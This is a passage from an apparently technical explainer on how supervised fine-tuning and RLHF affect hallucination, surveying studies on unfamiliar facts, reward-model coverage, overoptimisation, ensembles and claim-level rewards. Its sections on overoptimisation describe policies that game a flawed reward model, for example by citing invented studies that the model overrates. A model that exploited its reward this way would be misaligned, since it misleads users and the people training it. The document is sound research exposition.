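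Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. They point out that a system that answered from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. RLHF doesn't minimise the pretraining loss, so it can move a model away from the statistics of its training text and towards abstention. The bound explains why models already have a problem when feedback begins. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that reward guessing for the problem persisting afterwards.

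### How imitation can teach a model to invent

Supervised fine-tuning can make the problem worse. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a procedure for reading answers from it. If the training examples include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi", a model that already has this fact learns to look it up and state it. If they also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, but the model has never come across *Solo*, it has nothing to look up. It then learns to produce a plausible title, even though the answer in the training example is correct.

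*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) restates the argument and considers what the model could learn from the second example. The model might memorise that one answer, which is harmless but of little use because developers want it to answer questions outside the examples. If it generalises instead, it learns to make things up.

Leo Gao had described the same problem two years earlier in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). A person who demonstrates a task acts on what they know, and a model that imitates them copies their confidence without having their knowledge. It guesses the missing information and then treats the guess as something it observed. Gao adds that nothing in the output shows that the model has guessed. Conversely, a model that knows more than the demonstrator learns to withhold some of what it knows.

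Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout a network, so it may add *Solo* to the model's store of facts, as pretraining would. The other was that InstructGPT's supervised version hallucinated less than the pretrained GPT-3 in Ouyang and colleagues' results. That comparison doesn't test Schulman's claim, because the model also learned other things from the examples, such as how to follow an instruction. A proper test has to vary the share of unfamiliar facts and hold the rest of the training constant.

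### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. Their questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covered 12 kinds of relation, such as where a place is.

The researchers first had to find out what the model knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four different worked examples, and collected 17 answers per prompt: the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong (36% of questions), "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right (17%), "maybe known" if the most likely answer was right under some prompts (23%), and "highly known" if it was right under all ten (24%).

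They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of the same size, with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on questions that were not in its training set. The copies always gave an answer, so every point of accuracy lost was a point gained in false answers. In one experiment, each copy trained on a single category:

| Training examples | All test questions, best point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known facts, best point | Highly known facts, after 50 passes |
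|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The "best point" is where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the training data. After 50 passes, the copy trained on unknown facts was wrong on 44% of the questions that the pretrained model had answered correctly under every prompt, even though all of the copy's training answers were true. Long training alone can't explain the drop, because the copy trained on highly known facts hardly changed.

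The model was much slower to learn unknown facts than known ones, and the harm grew as it learned them. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / size of training set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / size of training set)

If half of the training set is unknown and the model learns all of it, the formula predicts that accuracy will fall by about 4 points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Learning unknown facts also reduced accuracy on seven relations that the team had held out of the training set, such as who founded an organisation, although the coefficient was smaller, at −3.0.

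The model learned the new answers but got worse at questions about other things, so fine-tuning did not simply add facts. However, the results limit how much of the problem Schulman's argument can explain. At the point in training when the model performed best, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference, because the model had not yet learned most of them. Stopping training early enough therefore avoids most of the damage, although Gekhman and colleagues warn that this is harder when a model trains on many tasks that peak at different times. They tested only one model, and only on short questions.

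The accuracy figure also doesn't show why the model got worse. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learned to answer questions without knowing the answers, and the effect on other relations supports this. Alternatively, memorising thousands of new facts may have damaged its knowledge of old ones.

A final experiment replaced the answer to every unknown question in the half-unknown training set with "I don't know". The model trained on the true answers got 43 of every 100 test questions right at its best point and 57 wrong. The model trained on the new labels attempted 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 abstentions per 100 questions. That is 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones than the first model. After 50 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the questions it attempted was still 61.8%.

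### What a model does when it has to guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the habit more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model can reduce its training loss on examples it cannot answer by learning which answers are common among them. It would then make the same blind guess for all of those examples, and should fall back on that guess when it is later given an unfamiliar question.

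Researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%, and unfamiliar questions made up half of the training set. For one copy of the model, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. For another copy, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. A model that can't tell which answer is correct can lower its loss on those unfamiliar questions from 1.39 to 0.69 by splitting its probability evenly between B and C instead of among all four letters.

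Both copies favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% B and 50% C. The second copy had learned how to guess from the training examples it couldn't answer, separately from how it handled the rest.

Kang and colleagues then used trivia questions with short written answers. They sampled 12 answers per question from the pretrained model and called a question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They trained one copy of the model on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second copy, trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, abstained more often instead. A third copy, trained on just as many "I don't know" labels that were not matched to the unfamiliar questions,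 abstained at about the same rate whether or not it was likely to know the answer.

The third copy matters most for human feedback. It saw as many examples of abstention as the second, so it had every chance to learn the phrase, but nothing in the labels showed it when to use the phrase. (Kang and colleagues also found that reward models fall back on a default score for unfamiliar answers, which can mislead the policy that trains on them.)

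### Later work and a challenge

Research since 2024 has mostly refined this account. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for mixing different types of knowledge in training and testing mainly short questions answered from memory. It also cites a 2025 finding that after a model learns a new fact, the answer's words become more likely even in unrelated contexts, so a model that has just learned *Solo* might give it as the answer to questions about other films. Such spillover from particular facts would differ from a general habit of guessing, and both could contribute to the losses Gekhman and colleagues measured.

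Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, question whether missing knowledge explains many of the errors current models make. They wrote 2,925 questions, each about a pair of similar scientists, with a description that fits both until a final fact rules one out. One question might describe a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and ask whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many of the cases where a model answered wrongly, it answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact by itself.

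Hu and colleagues think that a strong association, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, overrides the condition in the question. Another of their tests has 500 everyday choices like whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Advice to walk to a car wash is a mistake in reasoning more than a false statement of fact, so only the scientist questions clearly concern hallucination as defined here. Those questions show that a model can have learned a fact and still give an answer that contradicts it. Such errors fit the general bound of Kalai and colleagues, which covers weak models as well as missing facts, but counting the facts that appear once in the training text would not predict them.

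### The boundary that raters cannot see

In the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues and Kang and colleagues, "I don't know" labels worked because the experimenters had measured what the model could answer, which took Gekhman and colleagues more than 15 million model runs for their full set of questions. The contractors who write and rate answers don't have these measurements. If a contractor looks up Adam Kalai's birthday and writes the correct date, the example is flawless by ordinary standards, but it can only teach a model that lacks the date to state dates it doesn't have. If the contractor writes "I don't know" because they don't know the date, the label reflects a gap in the contractor's knowledge rather than the model's, much like the mismatched labels in Kang and colleagues' third copy.

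Better-informed contractors would not solve this, and could make it worse by including more facts that the model lacks. The right example also depends on the model. The Decoder reports Schulman's prediction that small models trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because those answers draw on facts that a smaller model never learned. Developers can test what a model knows first and choose examples to fit it. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took this approach when it fine-tuned Llama 3.

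Goldberg explains that reinforcement learning can avoid this problem because the model writes its own answers, so raters don't need to know what the model knows. A model that picks birthdays at random will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and if raters reject the wrong dates, guessing will earn less reward than abstaining. This works only if raters can recognise a wrong date and the model says "I don't know" often enough for them to reward it. Schulman proposed using supervised examples to show the model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

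The plan also depends on the model having an internal signal of whether it knows an answer. Schulman thought models do have one, at least for simple questions. Feedback would then have to teach the model to abstain when that signal is weak, even on questions no rater will judge, which are the vast majority.

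## Too few judgements: a reward model on answers nobody rated

Schulman's plan works only if wrong dates get low scores. During reinforcement learning the scores come from the reward model, which learned to score answers only from the raters' small sample of judgements. If it gives an invented birthday a high score, the policy learns to invent birthdays, even if every rater was careful and well informed.

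### Prompt coverage and answer coverage

Chaudhari and colleagues define two coverage ratios, one for prompts and one for answers to those prompts. Spending more of a fixed budget on one leaves less for the other. A developer who can pay for 10,000 comparisons might collect one on each of 10,000 prompts, which favours prompt coverage, or 100 on each of 100 prompts, which favours answer coverage.

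Both ratios are tiny in practice, so many different reward functions fit the same labels. Chaudhari and colleagues imagine an "oracular" reward, the score that a rater's real preferences would give to every possible answer. A reward model can match it on all the rated answers and still be wrong about most others. Suppose that in every rated pair, the better answer was both more accurate and more detailed. A reward model that counts correct statements fits these labels perfectly, and so does one that counts names and dates. The two would give different scores to a biography full of invented dates, but if the sample has no such biography, we can't tell from the labels which one is right.

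A reward model can judge answers nobody rated if patterns in the rated answers carry over to them. The 10^450 possible strings of 100 tokens don't rule this out by themselves, since spam filters work even though the number of possible emails is also enormous. Reward models start out as pretrained language models, which already represent features such as tone, topic and grammar, so they don't have to learn these from the labels.

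In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts and tested them on 128 other prompts. They judged quality with a much larger reward model. By that standard, the answers the trained models scored highest were better than average, so the models had learned something that applied to new prompts.

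Reward models generalize much less well from judgements about facts than from judgements about style. A rater's preference for a polite reply over a rude one teaches the reward model something about millions of other replies, but a rater's rejection of 15-06 as Adam Kalai's birthday teaches it nothing about anyone else's birthday. For arbitrary facts like these, the reward model depends mostly on what it learned in pretraining. It may have learned fewer of them than the policy it scores, since it can be much smaller, as InstructGPT's was.

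### How a wrong score reaches the policy

The best possible policy weights each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the drift penalty. Overrating an answer by one point therefore multiplies its odds by exp(1/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. If the starting model writes an invented claim once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores that claim one point above every other answer, then with β at 0.1 the best possible policy is about twice as likely to write the claim as not to.

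Chaudhari and colleagues use the same formula to compare this policy with one trained on the oracular reward. The loss in quality depends on how wrong the scores are and how likely the starting model was to write the answers, so wrong scores for gibberish hardly matter. Their calculation probably understates the loss because it counts errors only on unrated prompts. It assumes that the reward model correctly scores every possible answer to a rated prompt, which is unlikely with answer coverage as low as they describe.

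They also call a reward model's incorrect generalisation one of the primary causes of hallucination, citing Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. That paper does not support the claim, because its bound concerns pretraining and involves no reward model or rater.

The reward model's mistakes could still add to hallucination after pretraining. To show that they do, researchers need to train policies on flawed reward models and measure how often those policies hallucinate.

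### Why harder optimisation can make answers worse

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. With 16 answers, the highest score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or about 2.5. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes about 1.25 points of that score on average.

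The score exaggerates the improvement in this case, but the answers do keep improving as n grows. Quality falls only if the reward model is badly wrong about some kind of answer that the search can reach. Suppose 1 answer in 100 cites an invented study, and these answers have a true quality of −2. Raters never saw one, and the reward model treats the citation as a sign of thoroughness, so it scores these answers above all others.

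| Answers sampled | Winner's average quality with random errors only | Chance that at least one answer cites an invented study | Winner's average quality with invented studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 4% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 15% | 0.8 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 47% | −0.1 |
| 256 | 2.0 | 92% | −1.7 |

Selecting from a few samples helps because invented studies rarely appear among them. With 256 samples, one nearly always appears and gets the highest reward. This is overoptimisation, which Lambert distinguishes from overfitting in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an overoptimised policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward no longer tracks what people want.

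Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold one.

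The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a sets how fast quality improves at the start, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). Halving b therefore lets the developer optimise twice as far and gain twice as much.

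With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues checked whether the small reward models had trained for too few steps. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while training once on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Larger reward models also did better with the same number of comparisons. Larger policies gained less from the reward model but did not overoptimise more.

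That work used models from the GPT-3 generation. Aouad and colleagues repeated it with a newer 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They measured how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the gain of the smallest reward model was almost exactly linear in √(log M) (R² = 0.992). One smooth curve fitted the whole range, so the threshold of 2,000 comparisons may be specific to the older models. For the same reward model, a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly (R² = 0.571).

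More comparisons therefore keep helping, but less and less. A hundredfold increase, from 30,000 comparisons to 3 million, raises √(log M) by only about 20%. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. They added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their curve measures the value of covering more prompts, not of having raters judge more answers to the same prompts.

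In both experiments, a model replaced the raters. Lambert describes a test by Bai and colleagues, also from 2022, that used preference data collected for training an assistant. They split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's score kept rising on that reward model but not on the other. Biases that the raters share should affect both halves alike, so the gap more likely comes from limited data.

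Overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which do without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

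### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar claims

Kang and colleagues studied factual accuracy directly, since general quality can fall without an increase in false statements. In their simplest experiments, reward models learned to mark answers to trivia and multiple-choice questions as correct or incorrect. Half the training answers to familiar questions were correct. For unfamiliar questions, one reward model's training answers were all correct and another's were all incorrect. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards marking every answer correct and the second towards marking every answer incorrect. Neither could judge the unfamiliar answers, so each used the label that such answers had in its training data.

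The researchers expected a high default to do more damage than a low one. Their reward for longer texts was +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one, so a claim with a 20% chance of being true should receive an average reward of −2. If the reward model estimates that chance at 80%, it gives the claim +1, and the policy gets a higher reward for including the claim than for leaving it out. If the estimate is too low, the policy may leave out something true, but it won't learn to invent claims.

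To test this, they trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries. One reward model, which they call standard, was trained on answers written by GPT-3.5. These contain facts that Llama hasn't learned, often with high scores, so the reward model can learn that unfamiliar claims tend to be true. The other, which they call conservative, was trained on answers written by Llama itself. When Llama writes about something it hasn't learned, it mostly makes things up, so the unfamiliar claims here mostly had low scores. FActScore, the automatic claim checker, supplied the labels for both.

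| Share of stated facts that were true | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar subjects, but the conservative one did not. The policy trained with the conservative reward model stated about as many true facts as the policy trained with the standard one, and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is wrong only about the format.

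Kang and colleagues credit the low default score. Another possible explanation is that the conservative reward model had better coverage of the answers it later had to score, because Llama wrote both those answers and the reward model's training answers. On either explanation, the choice of which answers to label made a large difference, even though both reward models used the same prompts.

Despite its errors, the standard reward model did not raise hallucination above its starting level. The share of true facts rose by 6 points for biographies and 9 for plots. The conservative reward model raised it by 17 and 35 points, so the standard one missed most of the available improvement. This is the best evidence here that a reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar answers affect hallucination, but it comes from one small model with automatic labels.

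Chen, Zhu and colleagues report a result in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that seems to contradict all this. They trained T5 language models, which are small and old by current standards, to write long answers to factual questions. Their reward models for factuality were 64% to 77% accurate, depending on how long they had been trained. Moderately accurate reward models produced more factual policies than the most accurate ones did. Chen and colleagues suggest that overly accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

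This is hard to accept because of how they measured success. They scored the policies' statements with another reward model instead of checking them against evidence. That model was right 77.8% of the time, hardly better than the best reward model under test, so the comparison may reflect its errors. The range of accuracies is also narrow. The shortest training run lasted two steps, and if that run produced the 64%, a nearly untrained reward model was only 13 points less accurate than the best one.

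Despite these objections, they may be right that accuracy on a fixed set of test answers needn't predict how a reward model will score the unusual answers that a policy finds by optimising against it. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence against this. In their experiments, reward models that did equally well on held-out comparisons tended to withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. But those comparisons measured agreement with a gold model on all kinds of instructions, and the result may not hold for factual claims.

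Testing Chaudhari and colleagues' causal claim would require varying only the number of human judgements and then counting false statements, which none of these researchers did.

### Fresh labels, ensembles and a stronger penalty

In the example of the invented studies, raters had never seen an answer that cited one. Once the policy starts citing them regularly, a developer can send its current answers to the raters, retrain the reward model on the new judgements, and continue training the policy. Repeated labelling spends the budget on answers the policy writes, so it can help even if overall coverage stays close to zero.

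Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. If the developer divides the same total distance d into k equal stages, with fresh labels at each, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k. Four stages instead of one would add about 1.4 × b × d. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. If a does stay the same, fresh labels would not remove the purely random errors that made up half of the winner's lead in the example with 16 answers.

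*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated labelling directly, but again with a larger reward model in place of people. That matters for hallucination because the larger model's verdicts are correct by construction, whereas new labels from human raters can correct only the falsehoods the raters recognise, such as a citation to a study that doesn't exist.

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons, usually from different random starting points. If they disagree about an answer, it is probably unlike the ones that raters judged. Suppose three reward models score the invented study at 7, 1 and −1. The average is 2.3, which could still be higher than the scores of other answers. A cautious developer uses the lowest score, −1, or subtracts from the average a penalty that grows with the disagreement.

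According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither cautious method led to overoptimisation, but simple averaging did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small drift penalty.

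Running several reward models takes a lot of computing resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that uses fewer, in which one network has three output layers that each give a separate score. This network reached a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models.

Ensembles may be less useful against invented facts. Members that start from the same pretrained model have the same gaps in knowledge, and they learn from the same labels. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that those labels determine the default score for unfamiliar claims. All the members could therefore overrate an invented birthday, leaving no disagreement to detect. Training each member on the policy's own answers, as Kang and colleagues did with their conservative reward model, might help more than adding members.

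Researchers disagree about how much a stronger drift penalty helps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy stop sooner, so ending training early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings, and Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given distance. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the policy's permitted divergence from its starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 2.3, slightly more than the divergence of 1.8 that results from picking the best of 16 answers.

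A drift penalty also keeps the policy close to a model that already hallucinates. Kang and colleagues' policies started from the supervised model, and 47% of the facts stated in that model's biographies were true. A penalty strong enough to prevent any drift would have kept the policies at 47%, below the 53% they reached with the flawed reward model.

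## One score for a whole answer

Even if raters have covered a prompt thoroughly and the reward model scores every answer as they would, the policy receives only one number per answer, which does not show where an error is.

Suppose the policy writes two biographies of the same person. Answer A makes nine true claims and one false one, an invented university degree. Answer B makes five claims, all true. The rater prefers A for its detail. Even a rater who spots the invented degree might reasonably choose A, since it has nine useful facts to B's five, but the label would still record only that the rater preferred A.

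### How the false claim gets reinforced

A language model generates one token at a time, so the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum with one term per token. The simplest reinforcement learning update multiplies that sum by the answer's reward, which gives every token's term the same weight.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and gives each one an "advantage":

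advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so A's advantage is +1 and B's is −1. The update makes every token in A more likely, including those that state the invented degree, and every token in B less likely, including those in its five true claims. Where A and B state the same facts in similar words, the two effects largely cancel, but nothing in this comparison offsets the increase for the invented degree. DPO has the same problem, because it raises the probability of the whole preferred answer.

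### What averaging and value estimates can do

Working out which part of an answer earned its reward is called credit assignment. Averaging over many answers does some of this work. If the policy includes a claim with probability p, and the rest of the answer doesn't depend on it, the average push on the claim is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the claim − average reward without it)

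Suppose the reward model takes off one point for the invented degree. Answers that mention it earn one point less on average than answers that don't, so on average training discourages mentioning it, even though A beat B. But everything else about the answers adds noise to their rewards. If that noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, four answers with the degree will have a higher average reward than four without it about 32% of the time. With a hundred of each, this happens less than 1% of the time.

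Training with whole-answer scores can therefore remove a falsehood that recurs in hundreds of sampled answers, if answers containing it score lower. An invented degree for an obscure person may appear in only one or two answers. But the habit of inventing degrees can recur across thousands of prompts, and averaging scores over those prompts may weaken it if the model has some internal signal that separates inventing from remembering.

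A value model can separate claims within a single answer. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses one to predict the final reward from the unfinished text. In its simplest setting, each token's advantage is the change in that prediction. If the prediction is 2.4 before the degree and 1.9 after it, the degree gets −0.5, whatever the answer as a whole earns. (In practice PPO usually blends in later changes too, which brings back some noise from the rest of the answer.)

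But the value model learns from the same whole-answer scores, and it has to recognise that the degree is invented. If it has no information about where the person studied, its prediction will hardly change. GRPO drops the value model to save computation, which also removes this way of separating claims.

### Asking raters where the error is

Raters can also mark individual errors, as in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). The model's task was to answer questions from supplied passages. The researchers fine-tuned T5-large, a small model, on 1,000 example answers and then collected feedback on its answers to about 2,850 other questions. Raters marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases and statements that were false or unsupported by the passages, and they noted missing information.

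A separate reward model learned each type of error. The one for facts gives +1 to a sentence it classes as correct and −1 to one with an error. The reward for token t is

r(t) = Σ w × R(segment that ends at t) − β · log(π(t)/π₀(t))

The sum runs over the three error types, each with its own weight w, and the last term is the usual drift penalty. The facts model had a weight of 0.5. If each claim in answer A were a separate sentence and the model classified them all correctly, it would give a reward of +0.5 at the end of nine sentences and −0.5 at the end of the one about the degree.

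For comparison, the same workers ranked whole answers, and the team trained another policy on those preferences. The facts model classified 74.9% of sentences as error-free after supervised fine-tuning, 78.1% after training on preferences and 81.6% after training on marked errors. The facts model is biased, since it had supplied part of the reward for the policy trained on marked errors, and it was only 77.8% accurate. But when workers marked errors in answers to 200 test questions, the three policies ranked in the same order.

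This comparison changes two things at once. The marked errors showed the policy where the problem was, and the workers had also answered a more precise question than "which answer is better?" The preference reward model predicted the workers' choices only 57.2% of the time, hardly better than chance, so the preference policy's training signal was weak as well as coarse.

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues, on toxic language, isolates the effect of the reward's location. One copy of GPT-2 received a single score for the complete text, and another received the change in the same program's score after each sentence. Those changes add up to the single score, apart from a constant, so the two copies differed only in when the reward arrived. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. Location clearly helped reduce toxicity, but it may not have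 the same effect on hallucination.

### From checked claims to token rewards

The best comparison for facts comes from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. Their method, RLFH, uses no human judgements. The policy writes an answer, splits it into atomic claims and compares each one with passages from Wikipedia. It labels the claim correct, wrong or vague, with separate labels for correct and wrong claims that the answer had hedged, and rates its importance from 1 to 5. The claim's reward is

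α × f(label) × |g(importance)|

Here f is positive for correct claims and negative for false or unverifiable ones, g converts the importance rating into a number, and α sets the weight of truth relative to informativeness. A text-matching algorithm finds each claim in the original answer and places the reward on the claim's last token. Each sentence also gets a reward for being informative, so the policy can't score well just by outputting nothing.

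Wen and colleagues trained copies of two models on 10,000 questions and varied only how they combined the rewards. A larger model then judged what share of the claims in an answer were supported. The table gives the average over three tests:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| One reward per answer | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| One reward per sentence | 65.5% | 66.9% |
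| One reward per claim | 66.8% | 68.6% |

Summing the same judgements into one number lost more than half the improvement for Qwen and more than four fifths for Llama.

The claim counts complicate this result. On all three tests, the Llama copy with one reward per answer made fewer false claims than the copy with one reward per claim, but also fewer true ones. On one set of questions, it averaged 3.6 true claims and 1.4 false ones per answer, against 6.2 and 2.1 for the other copy. The single reward apparently taught it to write less, while claim rewards let the other copy keep more true claims. For Qwen, however, claim rewards reduced the share of biography requests it answered from 73% to 59%, so part of its gain came from declining to answer.

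### Rewarding the steps before a checked answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer, and developers often train them with an automatically checked reward for that answer alone. This reward is just as sparse, though it does not come from human preferences. Li and Ng (2025) argue in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that this kind of training increases hallucination.

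One study compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% of questions truthfully and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2%. On HaluEval, where the model has to pick the correct one of two answers, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8%. The gap on TruthfulQA was much wider for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 36.7% against 6.9% for its reasoning counterpart.

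That last pair provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, because the reasoning model had learned by imitating text that R1 wrote. The same is true of three other pairs. Their losses could equally come from imitating a model with more knowledge, the problem Schulman described. Only two pairs involve a model trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning, and both consist of released models that may differ in other ways. In the same results, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests.

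Li and Ng support their claim with a theoretical argument about a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. In the simplest algorithm, the update is zero unless the answer is correct, so its variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. As p approaches zero, the variance shrinks, but it grows relative to the square of the average update. If all correct answers produce the same update, this ratio is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%. On hard questions, the policy therefore learns from rare updates that are much larger than the average.

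The next step in the argument is that a policy in this position has to keep trying varied answers, which raises the risk of false ones. This step requires every untried answer to keep some minimum probability, which the proof assumes rather than shows. The final step is that a policy certain of a wrong answer never samples a correct one, gets no reward and so never changes. This holds only if the policy gives the wrong answer a probability of exactly 1, although a policy close to that would also learn very slowly.

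Such a trap would explain why training fails to remove a confident error, but not why it would add one. The trap also requires all wrong answers to earn the same reward. A reward model trained on preferences scores wrong answers differently, so training would still update the policy, though not necessarily towards the truth.

The proposed remedy, FSPO, scores each sentence of the reasoning as 1 if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. It adds the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer. It also reverses the advantage of any sentence whose score has the opposite sign. In the biography example, A's nine true claims would keep an advantage of +1, the invented degree would change to −1, and B's five true claims would change from −1 to +1.

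Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. The model's TruthfulQA score rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its HaluEval accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. FSPO also beat training on final answers alone in their experiments.

In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later reran FSPO on two models with 3 billion parameters and did not reproduce that advantage. FSPO beat the untrained models, but did worse than training on format and final answers alone on seven of eight hallucination scores. This isn't decisive, because the models were smaller than the original ones and the team was testing a rival method.

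The same experiments cast doubt on the idea that a single checked reward causes hallucination by itself, because the choice of training questions mattered at least as much as how finely the reward was divided. Training only on mathematics lowered all eight scores, but adding factual questions, with the same kind of reward, raised all eight above their starting level. Qwen's TruthfulQA score was 30.4% before training, 18.1% after mathematics alone and 42.6% after the mixture.

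### Claim-level rewards in 2026

FARCA tries to fix two weaknesses of sentence rewards. One sentence can contain both true and false claims, and the program that checks them can be wrong. The method has GPT-4o split the reasoning into claims and find the words that state each one. A checking model then gives the claim a score r between −1 and 1. To see whether the verdict rests on evidence, FARCA removes the most relevant evidence sentence and checks again. The more the score changes, the closer the weight w is to 1. The claim's tokens receive

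(1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

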